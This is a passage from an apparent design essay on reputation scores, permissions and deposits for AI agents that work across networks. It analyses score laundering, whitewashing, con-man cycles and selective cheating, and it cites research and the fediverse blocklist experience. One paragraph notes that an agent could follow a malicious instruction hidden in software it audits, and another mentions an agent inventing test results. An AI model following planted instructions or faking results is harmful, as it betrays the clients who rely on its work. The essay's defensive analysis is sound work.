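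The formula can also produce negative weights, although Agudo and colleagues say that weights run from 0 to 1. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart, which gives a weight of −0.41. Suppose a user has a score of 0.5 at a site identical to the new one and a perfect 1.0 at a site 1.41 away. The perfect score would lower the user's estimate from 0.5 to 0.15. Treating negative weights as zero fixes this.

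For AI agents, a bigger problem is that similar motives don't imply similar skills. P wants both A's translations and its audits to earn money, so the two contexts would have the same vector, and A's translation score of 0.881 would become its auditing score. South could keep the weighted average but replace the motive-based weights with the measured link between kinds of work suggested earlier. It would also have to account for the number of ratings, because the formula gives a score based on two ratings the same influence as one based on two thousand. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the result, among other uses, as a newcomer's initial score, which South could treat as a weak prior.

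The scheme also reduces privacy, because the identity provider learns each user's standing everywhere. Agudo and colleagues assume that the provider is trustworthy.

### AGTP-TRUST and competing score providers

AGTP-TRUST standardises the format around the score but leaves the scoring formula to each issuer. It is an individual Internet-Draft by one author, Hood, rather than an adopted standard, and the June 2026 version expires on 30 December 2026. Hood describes the list of dimensions given earlier, the method of calculation and parts of the registration procedure as placeholders.

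The draft sorts agents into three tiers by how well their identity is verified. A Tier 1 agent has passed one of three checks: control of an internet domain, an entry in a public log, or control of both a domain and a blockchain address. A Tier 2 agent's operator only claims to belong to an organisation, so the agent's identity document must carry a warning. Tier 3 is for experiments, and developers must not use it in live systems. Tiers are separate from scores, so a Tier 1 agent that behaves badly might score 0.30 while a Tier 2 agent with a good history scores 0.85.

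The issuer signs the score, its dimensions and the time of calculation together, so nobody can attach a new date to an old score. Before relying on a score, the receiver must check that:

1. the signature is valid
2. the score lies between 0 and 1
3. the score is recent enough
4. the issuer is one it accepts.

Hood recommends a maximum score age of 24 hours for looking up information, five minutes for actions that change something outside the agent, and 30 seconds for purchases. These limits stop an agent from presenting a score from before its latest misconduct, if the issuer has heard about the misconduct. They don't limit the age of the evidence behind the score. North could sign A's auditing score 20 seconds before a purchase even if both audits were a year old, so South would still need the dates of the audits.

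Hood compares score providers to credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax. Bureaus collect evidence from many sources and apply their own formulas, so they may score the same person differently. Each lender decides which bureau to use. The draft invites the bureaus to start scoring agents, since they already have procedures for handling disputes and complying with regulations.

The comparison is weaker for identity, because an operator can register another agent in minutes, while a person can't easily get a new national identity number. It also matters who chooses the bureau. Suppose five providers score A, whose true quality is 0.7, and each makes an independent error of about 0.1. If P showed South only the highest score, that score would average about 0.82. South should therefore name the providers it accepts and request their scores itself.

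Hood also treats the formula as a provider's intellectual property while recommending that providers publish a description of it. South could read the description but couldn't confirm that a provider had followed it. An attacker who took over a provider could issue any score, and Hood acknowledges that the protocol can't prevent this. The draft suggests using several independent issuers and recording scores in a public log. It does not yet specify how to send a signed score separately from the agent's identity document.

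### Scores a receiver can recompute

Other designs let South check the arithmetic. Chard and colleagues publish Cairn's formula, so anyone who has the ratings, their weights and their dates can repeat the calculation. ERC-8004 keeps the ratings themselves on public blockchains, so South could apply any formula to them.

*Trust Without Trusting* describes MolTrust, an agent registry that has run since March 2026. Both parties sign a record of each interaction, and MolTrust stores hashes of the records on a blockchain and calculates a score. The paper's main proposal lets outsiders recompute whether enough independent organisations have adopted a shared rule, not the score itself. In the planned full version, at least 101 organisations in at least four independent groups must take part. No organisation may hold more than 10% of the voting weight, no group may hold more than 33%, and 31 days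 must pass without a valid objection. Software determines the groups from who endorses whom, so a company can't count as several groups just by describing itself in different ways.

Recomputing a score can reveal that the issuer miscalculated or ignored its own rules, but not that the evidence was false or incomplete. If North deleted a failed audit before publishing A's record, every network that repeated the calculation would get the same inflated score.

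Publishing the evidence permanently also makes it hard to honour requests to erase personal data. MolTrust's design stores only coded references to organisations on the blockchain, and destroying a secret key makes those references impossible to trace. In the first phase, anyone who wants to check the data must sign a data-processing agreement. Later, zero-knowledge proofs would confirm the calculation without revealing the data, but nobody has built that part. One company still runs the registry. The registry has only dozens of agents, so its defences haven't faced a large attack.

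### Laundering scores through a lax network

Suppose a third network, West, accepts ratings from anyone. A dishonest operator gives its own translator 500 fake ratings there. South has a belief of 0.1 in West, so if South saw the record directly, it would give the translator an expected value of 0.55. But North accepts West's ratings and signs them as its own. South then applies its belief of 0.6 in North and gets 0.80, which is higher than the 0.729 it gives A for real work.

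A commenter in *Federated Reputation*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, predicted that attackers who couldn't get into a well-run forum would build up standing on a less carefully policed one that it trusted. To prevent this, every record should name the network where the work took place, and South should also consider its own opinion of that network. North could still lie about where a record came from, but then South would have a specific false statement to hold against it.

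Federated social networks have tried a stronger remedy. The fediverse consists of thousands of independently run servers, many of them running Mastodon, whose users can talk to each other. dbzer0's *Fediseer* introduced a service in which servers vouch for one another, starting from a single root server. If a server vouches for spammers, its guarantor can withdraw support, which removes that server and every server that depends on its guarantees from the shared list of approved servers.

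A lax issuer therefore has something to lose, and one decision can remove dozens of fakes. It also removes honest servers on the same branch until someone else vouches for them. South could instead drop only the records that came solely through West and keep those that another network had checked independently.

A guarantee in Fediseer means only that a server isn't a source of spam. dbzer0's *Fediseer multi-domain Endorsement and Censures* describes how Fediseer added separate censures for servers that are objectionable in other ways, and let a server combine endorsements from several others it chooses. Similarly, South might trust North to exclude fake clients but disagree with its standard for a good audit.

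### One job counted several times

If North shares A's record with other networks, South may receive the same 40 translations from each of them. The usual way to combine independent opinions in subjective logic is cumulative fusion, which in effect adds up their evidence. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) notes that uncertainty approaches zero as more opinions are added. That is a mistake when they all describe the same jobs. If South has a belief of 0.6 in every network, the copies gradually cancel its discount:

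| Networks sending the same record | Expected value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.791 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.07 |

*PaTAS* (2025), a framework that uses subjective logic to assess neural networks, combines opinions differently depending on whether their sources are independent or correlated. Averaging identical opinions would leave A at 0.729 however many copies arrived. But South can choose averaging only if it knows the opinions overlap, so exported records need job numbers that stay the same on every network.

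Fediverse moderators face the same problem without job numbers. Many share blocklists of servers that they consider harmful. *My Fediverse blocklists* (Seirdy, 2023) describes a list of servers that appear on at least 15 of 27 other lists, with some exceptions. Seirdy set the threshold above a simple majority of 14 because some of the 27 largely copied each other or Seirdy's own list. thenexus.today's *Blocklists in the fediverse* reports a suggestion to treat connected lists, such as those from servers with the same moderators, as a single source.

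Copying can also make a listing permanent. Once enough servers block a target, it appears on a consensus list. Other servers import that list, and their blocks then count as further agreement. Seirdy prevents this by listing only servers that Seirdy's own server also blocks, so an operator who wants a server removed has to convince only one person.

Seirdy also plants fake entries, which importers are supposed to delete after reading the instructions. A list that still contains them was probably copied without review. Networks could trace shared records in a similar way, by adding a clearly labelled dummy agent to each export and looking for it in other networks' exports.

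In 2023 Seirdy helped another moderator, Oliphant, build merged blocklists. One of their sources was a single-user server whose owner had blocked some servers for personal reasons, including discomfort with discussions of sex. The largest merged list didn't require broad agreement, so it included those personal blocks, and other administrators might import them. The owner had warned Seirdy and Oliphant about the personal blocks, but the list format had no room for the warning. Gehl's *Fediverse Blocklists* identifies this as a general weakness of blocklists, which show who is on them but not the criteria for inclusion.

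### Bans that do not travel

If North banned A for inventing test results, P could apply to South without mentioning North. Hood reserves a score of 0.00 for agents that an issuer has found untrustworthy, so one network can pass a ban to another as a score, but P has no reason to present such a score. South would have to ask North directly or learn of the ban from a shared list.

The fediverse has the same gap. Only the administrator of a user's home server can punish that user, so other servers have to use persuasion, filter or block the whole server, or put up with the problem. Gehl reports that blocked harassers can open an account elsewhere, and one interviewee estimated that setting up a new server takes 20 minutes. Seirdy re-lists a server that moves to a new address under the same staff if they have made no visible attempt to change its reputation. MolTrust does something similar automatically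 by attaching violations to the operator's identity, so they follow the operator to a newly registered agent, but only if the operator keeps the same identity.

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 cases from 2021 and 2022 in which one fediverse server blocked another. They followed 661 accounts that had been in contact across the broken connections and compared them with similar accounts elsewhere. Activity fell among accounts on the blocked servers but not among those on the blocking servers. The blocks had no measurable effect on how toxic posts were. South might likewise be able to cut off a lax network with little harm to its own members, but shouldn't expect that to improve the behavior of the network's agents. The analogy is loose, since losing a conversation partner is different from losing a supplier.

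If networks automatically adopted each other's bans, mistaken bans would spread as easily as correct ones. PopSolutions Cooperative's draft *SysAdmin Chain of Trust for Federated Moderation* (2026) proposes that administrators sign their moderation decisions and pass them along chains of trust. A signature would show who made a decision, but South would also need to know why. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues found in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) that only 364 of 1,807 Mastodon servers published their blocklists, and only 169 of those gave reasons. One of the 12 people they interviewed feared that hostile users would organise false complaints against marginalised groups.

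Corrections spread even less reliably than bans. Seirdy warns that regularly importing the main list doesn't undo entries Seirdy has since retracted, so a separate list of retractions is necessary. *Deprecation notice CARIAD Domain Observatory transition* (2026), from IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, announced the closure of a web service that tracked which servers the large Mastodon servers block. IFTAS replaced the service with downloadable lists at agreement levels of 51%, 66% and 80%. It planned to retire the old file on 30 September 2026, and a server that never switched could keep enforcing outdated blocks.

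The lists have an appeals process, and IFTAS removes a server when too few sources still block it. IFTAS also warns that its sources lean towards North American and European views, and that the list includes Meta's Threads because many servers block it. High agreement therefore shows that a server is unpopular with other servers, but not necessarily that it is dangerous.

A ban from North should include the reason, the evidence, the version of A involved, and an expiry date. South could then suspend A from similar work while a reviewer examines the evidence, and lift the suspension if North withdraws the ban or fails to support it. If the evidence showed that P had ordered the false reports, South could extend the suspension to P's other agents.

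## Turning scores into permissions, limits and deposits

Suppose no network has banned A, and South takes North's record at face value. South still has to decide whether A's auditing mean of 0.75 is good enough. In this invented example, a good audit is worth $100 to South after A's fee, and a bad one costs South $400 because it releases software with a serious flaw. If p is the chance of a good audit, the expected value of hiring A is

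100p − 400(1 − p) = 500p − 400.

| Record South uses | Chance of a good audit | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two audits | 0.750 | −$25 | refuse |
| All 42 jobs pooled | 0.886 | +$43 | hire |

Using the pooled record, South would accept a job it should expect to lose money on, because 40 of the 42 jobs were translations.

Both rows assume that A's past success rate applies to this job. That holds only if A is still the same version, the software is about as hard to audit, and a "good" rating on North means the audit was good. With only two audits, the results also depend heavily on the starting assumption. If South started from the 85% average for audits on North, as in an earlier example, A's mean would be 0.925 and the expected value +$62.50. If South discounted the record because of its doubts about North, the mean would be 0.65 and the expected value −$75. South therefore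 has good reason to look for an option between hiring A outright and refusing.

### Fixed thresholds and expected loss

South could simply require a score of 0.8 for every job. That happens to be the break-even point for this audit, since a job is worth accepting when p is greater than

loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure).

For other jobs the same threshold would be badly wrong:

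| Audit | Gain if good | Loss if bad | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby site | $100 | $25 | 0.20 |
| South's software | $100 | $400 | 0.80 |
| Payment system | $100 | $9,900 | 0.99 |

A threshold of 0.8 would exclude many useful agents from the hobby site. It would also let an agent audit the payment system even if it fails one time in five, at an average loss of $1,900.

With fixed thresholds, operators know in advance what scores their agents need, and clients don't have to estimate the loss from a failure, which many would do badly. A reasonable compromise is to sort jobs into a few risk classes and set each class's threshold from a rough estimate of the loss. Clients also need an absolute limit for losses they couldn't survive, because one ruinous failure can produce the same average loss as many small ones.

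The formula takes a forecast as input, so South should use the mean rather than Cairn's composite, which moves toward 0.5 when there is little evidence. To rank agents, South should compare their expected values after fees. On this job, an agent with a success rate of 0.95 is worth $25 more than one with a rate of 0.90, so the second is the better choice if it charges $30 less.

### A smaller first job, a check or a deposit

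South could begin by having A audit two small parts of the software, one after the other, stopping after any failure. Suppose each audit is worth $10 to South if A does it well and costs South $40 if A does it badly.

| Step | Chance of getting this far | Chance of a good audit | Expected value of the step | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First small audit | 1.00 | 0.750 | −$2.50 | −$2.50 |
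| Second small audit | 0.75 | 0.800 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Full audit | 0.60 | 0.833 | +$16.67 | +$10.00 |

The whole plan is worth $7.50, compared with −$25 for hiring A immediately. But South must check whether each small audit was good before continuing, and an expert's fee for this could easily exceed $7.50. The trial makes more sense if South has ten full audits to assign, because it would then be worth at least $97.50.

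A trial helps only when there is still something to learn about the agent. An agent with 299 good audits and 99 bad ones also has a mean of 0.75, but two more successes would raise the mean only to 0.751, and South would still refuse. The amount of evidence therefore affects whether a trial is worthwhile, even though it doesn't affect the expected value of a single job.

An independent review can change the decision without a trial. Suppose a reviewer charges $20, catches 80% of bad audits and never rejects a good one. If the reviewer catches a bad audit, A refunds its fee and South loses only the $20.

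| Chance of a good audit | Without a check | With a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −$150 | −$10 | refuse |
| 0.75 | −$25 | +$35 | hire with a check |
| 0.90 | +$50 | +$62 | hire with a check |
| 0.95 | +$75 | +$71 | hire without a check |

South should refuse agents that score below about 0.56, check every job from those between 0.56 and 0.94, and check only a random sample of jobs from those above 0.94. Without the random checks, it would never notice if a highly rated agent got worse.

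P could also leave a deposit that goes to South if the audit turns out to be bad. At A's current mean, each dollar of deposit is worth 25 cents to South, so a deposit of more than $100 would make the job acceptable. P's willingness to leave the deposit is also evidence about A, because a $100 deposit costs P an average of $5 if P knows that A fails 5% of the time, but $40 if P knows that A fails 40% of the time. The deposit has to stay in place until someone can judge the audit, which may take months, and it may have to be larger to deter deliberate fraud.

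### Permissions that grow with the record

After deciding to hire A, South has to choose what A may read, change and spend. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which less trusted agents face spending caps and mandatory oversight while agents with high reputations work with little intervention. For routine, easily reversed tasks, an agent could hold standing permissions based on a certificate, membership of an organisation or a high enough score. For high-stakes work such as healthcare, it would get access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only with a person's approval.

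South might set these levels for security audits, in an invented example:

| Level | Record required | Access | Spending per job | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | verified operator | a test copy with invented data | none | an expert reviews every report |
| Limited | 5 reviewed audits, mean of at least 0.80 | read-only access to real code | $50 | an expert reviews every report |
| Established | 40 reviewed audits, mean of at least 0.94 | code and access logs | $500 | an expert reviews a random tenth |

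A would start at the trial level because no expert reviewed its two audits. A person would have to approve any change to a live system, whatever the agent's level. A good record is weak protection against the confused deputy problem, where an attacker tricks a program into misusing permissions it legitimately holds. Even after auditing 40 programs well, A could follow a malicious instruction hidden in the next one.

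South can base spending limits on expected loss. If it accepts an average loss of $25 per job and A fails a quarter of the time, A's limit is $25/0.25, or $100. An agent that fails 5% of the time would get $500. South should also cap the limit, because it grows without bound as the failure rate approaches zero.

Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent that hires another pass on only the permissions needed for that part of the work. An agent hired to translate a program's comments, for example, could read the comments but not the access logs. They also propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's permissions, and those of any agents it has hired, if its reputation score suddenly drops.

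South should trigger the circuit breaker on new, serious evidence rather than a drop in A's composite, and pause access while someone investigates. Under Cairn's formula, the composite can drop just because A has been idle. Ten false complaints could also lower it enough to trigger the breaker and interrupt A halfway through an audit. Setting the score for removing a permission below the score for granting it would stop an agent near the threshold from repeatedly gaining and losing access.

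### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

An agent with no record might belong to an honest beginner or to a cheat who has abandoned a bad name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much a community loses because of this uncertainty. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 while the partner loses 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

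If names were permanent, players could cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When names are free, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning under a new name. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating after anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is to require dues from newcomers. Established players cooperate with each other but in some rounds take advantage of newcomers, who have to accept it. Suppose newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round. A cheat gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round under a new name. If dues are collected in that round, the cheat loses 2 when it meets an established player and 1 when it meets another newcomer, because it can no longer collect dues itself. The average loss is 1.9.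 Collecting dues in about 58% of rounds is just enough to remove the gain from cheating, since 0.9 × 0.585 × 1.9 = 1.

The average payoff per round then falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α),

which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can do substantially better. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a cost of cheap identities that a network can shift or reduce but can't remove while identities stay cheap.

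Honest newcomers bear this cost first, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. If they stay, they recover part of it by collecting dues from later arrivals, but they may recover nothing if they leave early.

Friedman and Resnick also find that small first jobs are less efficient than payments from newcomers to established members, because a small job gives up gains that both parties could have had, while a payment, such as a lower price, only moves money between them. But their model treats reputation only as an incentive, and its players don't differ in skill. South doesn't know whether A is good at auditing, and a lower price wouldn't help it find out. Trial work is therefore more valuable for AI agents than the model implies.

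### Ways to admit a newcomer

Chishti and colleagues suggest higher deposits, isolated test tasks or demonstrations for new agents, but leave the right balance to future research. Each option gives South different information and excludes different people:

| Method | What the newcomer gives up | What South learns | Who may be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price | income | little, unless it checks the work | operators who can't afford to work cheaply |
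| Trial work and small limits | time and larger jobs | how the agent performs on small jobs | agents whose work can't be divided |
| Deposit | use of the money | how much the operator will bet on its agent | poorer operators |
| Entry fee | the money itself | very little | poorer operators |
| Sponsorship | some independence | what an established operator thinks | operators without contacts |

Entry fees make the dues explicit, but they work badly when participants differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee would have to be over 100 to stop a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1. Poor players stay for an average of ten rounds and can expect to earn only about 10, so the fee would keep them out. A large AI company and a student with one agent might differ by at least as much.

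A deposit is fairer because honest operators get it back, but it requires an authority to decide who has misbehaved. With sponsorship, an established operator lends a newcomer part of its own limit. If a sponsor with a $500 limit lends $100, it can use only $400 until the newcomer has built a record, and it loses the $100 if the newcomer cheats. A sponsor therefore can't vouch for an unlimited number of newcomers, but sponsorship still favours people who already know someone on the network.

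Friedman and Resnick prefer to make identities harder to replace. A trusted intermediary would check each person's identity and issue them one pseudonym for each marketplace. The intermediary would use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to sign the pseudonym without seeing it. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without fees, and players don't have to reveal their real names to each other. For AI agents, South would have to issue pseudonyms to the people who control the operators, because one person can own several companies.

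### What a network owes the operators it rates

A refusal or a lower limit can cost P income, so P should get a reason it can act on. For example, South could tell P that it counted two audits with a mean of 0.75, that this job required 0.80, and that an expert check or a deposit of more than $100 would change the decision. A notice that says only "insufficient reputation" would not help P. Publishing the rule helps cheats aim just above the threshold, but South can keep secret which jobs it will check.

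P also needs to see the records behind A's score so it can point out a rating that belongs to another agent or a job counted twice. If North corrects a rating, it should recalculate the score and notify every network that received the old score.

Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear appeals. South may have to suspend A at once if it seems dangerous, but the suspension could end after seven days unless a reviewer confirms it. Without a deadline, a rival could keep A out of work for months with a false complaint.

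Penalties should expire too. A penalty for late reports might end after ten punctual ones, while a ban for inventing test results might last until P shows that it has fixed the cause. Tomašev and colleagues add that contracts should protect the agent's side as well as the client's, for example by compensating it when a client cancels a task.

### When EU law reaches a score

Some of these protections may be legal duties when P is an individual. The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring by AI systems. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that meets at least one of two conditions:

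- it happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
- it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, found that no authority had announced any enforcement.

A's own score is outside the ban because A isn't a person. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude companies' scores from the ban in principle, unless a score combines evaluations of individuals, such as employees, and directly affects them. Simple averages of user ratings, like those for drivers, are outside the ban unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate the person. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

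The ban could apply if P were a freelancer and an AI system lowered P's score for angry social media posts or unpaid parking fines, which have no apparent connection to security audits. Restricting P's audits because of earlier botched audits is much safer, if the restriction fits the fault. Barring P for life over one late report might be too harsh. South couldn't avoid the ban by getting the score from North, because the guidelines also cover scores produced by another organisation.

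Privileges can raise the same problem, since favouring some people means treating others less well. But the guidelines allow a shopping site to offer faster refunds to customers with good records if everyone else can still use the standard process. Graduated permissions are easier to defend when newcomers also have a basic way to get work.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is likely to matter more often. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but they can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Losing one $100 job is probably too minor to qualify, but exclusion from a network where P earns a living might qualify.

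In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it to decide whether to make or end a contract. North could therefore be responsible for a decision about P even though South made the final choice. In a later case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind such a score. A score provider that treats its formula as intellectual property would still have to give P an explanation.

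These rules may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi then found that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped that change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council announced on 21 October 2026 that it had agreed on a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but as of the next day Parliament had yet to agree on its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force.

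The right to see one's own data is also under discussion. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the package would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights as workers, and freelance operators might need to do the same. Separately, the Council approved amendments to the AI Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), so builders should check the amended text.

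### Should operator scores be public?

If operators' scores are public, clients can check them before contacting an operator, and an operator with a bad score loses work everywhere. Researchers can also look for errors or bias in the scores, which is much harder when each operator sees only its own. Secret scores would weaken the incentive that makes operator sanctions useful.

Other sites can copy a public score and keep displaying it after a successful appeal. Rivals can see which operators have short records and would suffer most from false complaints. A public score can also connect activities that a person wants to keep separate. Friedman and Resnick give the example of someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys and doesn't want to use one pseudonym for both. They note that using each pseudonym across a broader marketplace improves accountability, because there is more history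 and a bad reputation follows the person further, but it also reduces privacy.

Publication is easiest to justify for companies, which have less claim to privacy and often run many agents. For individual operators, South could publish each agent's score under a pseudonym and show the operator's score only to clients considering a job. P shouldn't be able to choose which parts to show. South could publish serious violations by individuals only after an appeal or after the deadline for appealing, and remove them when the penalty expired.

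## Preventing the abuse of an earned reputation

A could earn all its ratings honestly and still cheat its next client. Checks for fake raters would not detect this risk, because the ratings are real. South therefore also has to consider whether P would gain more by abusing A's good reputation than by keeping it.

### What one betrayal is worth

In a hypothetical example, agent A earns $100 a week and holds $3,000 that clients have paid in advance. Its operator, P, could keep the money, deliver nothing and abandon A's identity. A new identity costs $5 and takes ten weeks to build a reputation, during which it earns nothing. If we ignore discounting (the lower value of later income), P gains $3,000 by cheating and loses 10 × $100 + $5 = $1,005, for a net gain of $1,995.

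South can remove this gain by holding a deposit of more than $1,995, which P forfeits by cheating, or by keeping the money A holds below $1,005. If P cheated anyway, a deposit of just over $1,995 would still leave the clients almost $1,005 short.

Both figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The middle column of the table is also the most that A can safely hold without a deposit.

| Change to the example | P's loss from cheating, without a deposit | Deposit that cancels the gain |
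|---|---|---|
| None | $1,005 | $1,995 |
| Earnings recover steadily over the ten weeks | about $505 | about $2,495 |
| P has another trusted agent ready to take over A's work | about $5 | about $2,995 |
| P plans to leave the market | $0 | $3,000 |
| Clients catch P only half the time | $502.50 on average | $4,995 |
| A holds $1,000 from each of ten clients | $1,005 | $8,995 |

The limit has to cover all of A's clients together, including those on North, so a client in the last row can't assume its own $1,000 is safe just because it is less than $1,005. The two networks would need to share A's running total, and they should also check that P hasn't pledged the same deposit to both.

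Detection matters most for audits, since flaws that an audit misses can stay hidden. If only one bad audit in ten were detected, the deposit would have to exceed $28,995, which few operators could afford. South would do better to spend money on checking audits.

ERC-8004 has no such limits. Zhang and colleagues warn that a buyer could risk any amount if its software turns an agent's score directly into payments. Few agents handle much money yet. On the Base blockchain, Xiong and colleagues could trace a median of $0.70 in payments per agent, and a mean of $16.74, up to May 2026.

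### Good behaviour followed by a large fraud

An agent can exploit its reputation without disappearing, by doing small jobs honestly and cheating on an occasional large one. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested this and other strategies in a simulated market where buyers paid in advance and took 14 days to discover fraud. All buyers reported honestly and could see each other's reports, which favoured the reputation systems. The table gives a cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's.

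| Strategy | Buyer's own experience only | Beta | TRAVOS | Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random half the time | 122% | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Cheat mainly on large sales | 146% | 126% | 225% | 35% |
| Be honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, then change names | 139% | 59% | 74% | 101% |
| Cheat from the start, then change names | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 292% |

Versions of Beta and TRAVOS that counted a $5 sale as much as a $500 one made random cheating unprofitable but failed against sellers who chose which sales to cheat on. Trunits, designed by Kerr and Cohen, requires a seller to set aside trust units in proportion to the price of each sale. The seller gets them back, with a bonus, if the buyer is satisfied, and loses them otherwise. A seller can't use the same units to back two sales at once. AgentValve similarly reserves trust for each payment.

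Two-thirds of the market's sellers were dishonest, which made it harsher than most real markets. But the dishonest sellers used simple, untuned strategies, so better-planned attacks might have earned more.

Weighting by value doesn't stop an agent that cheats at regular intervals. *DART* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) describes simulations of a "con-man" agent that cooperated a fixed number of times, cheated once and repeated the cycle. Its ReGreT trust score, on a scale from −1 to 1, settled at 0.66 when it cheated after every five honest turns and at 0.95 when it cheated after every 40. These scores almost exactly match the share of honest turns (five out of six is 0.67 on that scale), so they accurately reflect how often the agent cheated, but they don't show how much a victim would lose.

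Their remedy, AER, restores trust more slowly after a betrayal and punishes each further betrayal more severely. Trust stayed low no matter how long the con-man waited between frauds. But an honest agent that made one mistake in every 41 jobs would produce the same pattern as the most patient con-man, so North should reserve AER for proven dishonesty.

An operator about to retire has no future income to protect, so South could keep P's deposit for several months after A's last job, long enough for most serious flaws to appear. South could also limit how many unfinished or unchecked jobs A has at once. Without such a limit, if A did one audit a week and flaws took five months to appear, P could sell more than 20 worthless audits before the first complaint.

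### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing is profitable whenever a new identity is worth more than a damaged one. An agent with 4 good jobs and 36 bad ones has a Beta mean of 0.12, but its operator can reset the score to 0.50 by registering the agent under a new identity. In Kerr and Cohen's simulation, changing names was profitable under every system tested, including Trunits, which gave each new seller some free trust units.

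The cheats also advertised every product, including those they couldn't supply, which made it harder for buyers to find honest sellers. A seller that delivers everything it advertises can also crowd out rivals by listing copies of the same agent. If a client chooses at random among equally rated agents, an operator with nine copies will be chosen over a rival with one agent 90% of the time. South should show all of one operator's equivalent agents as a single offer.

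Besides verifying operators and charging the dues that Friedman and Resnick analysed, South could require an operator to settle open complaints before registering another agent. None of these measures stops an operator who uses someone else's identity.

### Easy jobs and cheap contexts

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. This can make the worse of two agents look better, as in an invented comparison of two auditors:

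| Auditor | Easy audits done well | Hard audits done well | Overall | Expected from an average agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 86 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 91% | 91.5% |
| Ambitious | 10 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 82% | 63.5% |

Ambitious is better at both easy and hard audits but has a lower overall score because it takes more hard ones. The last column is based on an assumed average agent that succeeds in 95% of easy audits and 60% of hard ones. Cautious does slightly worse than this average agent, and Ambitious does much better.

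North could publish separate results for easy and hard jobs, or this comparison. It would have to rate each job's difficulty beforehand, using features such as the size of the program, so an agent couldn't call a job hard after failing it. But difficulty is often unclear in advance. North also shouldn't penalise every refusal, because an agent helps clients when it declines work beyond its ability.

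An agent can also build trust in a low-stakes context and abuse it in a high-stakes one, for example by doing 40 translations at $5 each before taking on a $5,000 security audit. Separate scores for each context prevent this, but A could still do 40 small audits of hobby sites before betraying a payment company. South therefore also needs to limit job size, and should raise the limits only after checking work of similar value.

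### Choosing whom to cheat

An agent can keep its score high while serving some clients badly. Suppose it serves large clients well 95% of the time and small ones only 40% of the time. If 80% of its clients are large, its overall success rate is 84%, so a small client relying on that score would expect good service more than twice as often as it gets it. The score would be even higher if small clients rarely left ratings or if North gave their ratings less weight.

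Clients that a seller has treated well may be the last to notice when it begins to cheat. Under TRAVOS, a buyer with enough experience of a seller stops considering other buyers' reports, so it misses their warnings. Kerr and Cohen believe this partly explains why cheating on large sales was so profitable in that system.

North could publish separate scores for new and returning clients, and for large and small ones, when it has enough ratings. It could also hide a client's size and rating history until the agent accepts the job, although an agent can still often recognise a valuable client from the job itself. Some differences between these scores will have innocent causes; small clients may write less precise instructions, for example. Reviewing a random sample of unrated jobs would help separate poor instructions from poor service.

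### Selling or renting a trusted identity

An operator can also profit from a good reputation by selling the identity that earned it. An honest newcomer would pay at most $1,005 for A's identity, which is what they would save by skipping the registration fee and the ten-week wait. A cheat who expected to take $3,000 would pay almost $3,000. In an open market, cheats would therefore tend to buy the most trusted identities, unless the network limited what each agent could hold.

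Such a market would also weaken the other defences. If P could buy another trusted identity for $300, betraying A would cost P only $300, and South would have to lower its $1,005 limit accordingly.

ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens. A transfer clears the agent's payment address but doesn't remove its ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) links transfers and feedback to the same agent number, which would let clients see which ratings came before a change of owner.

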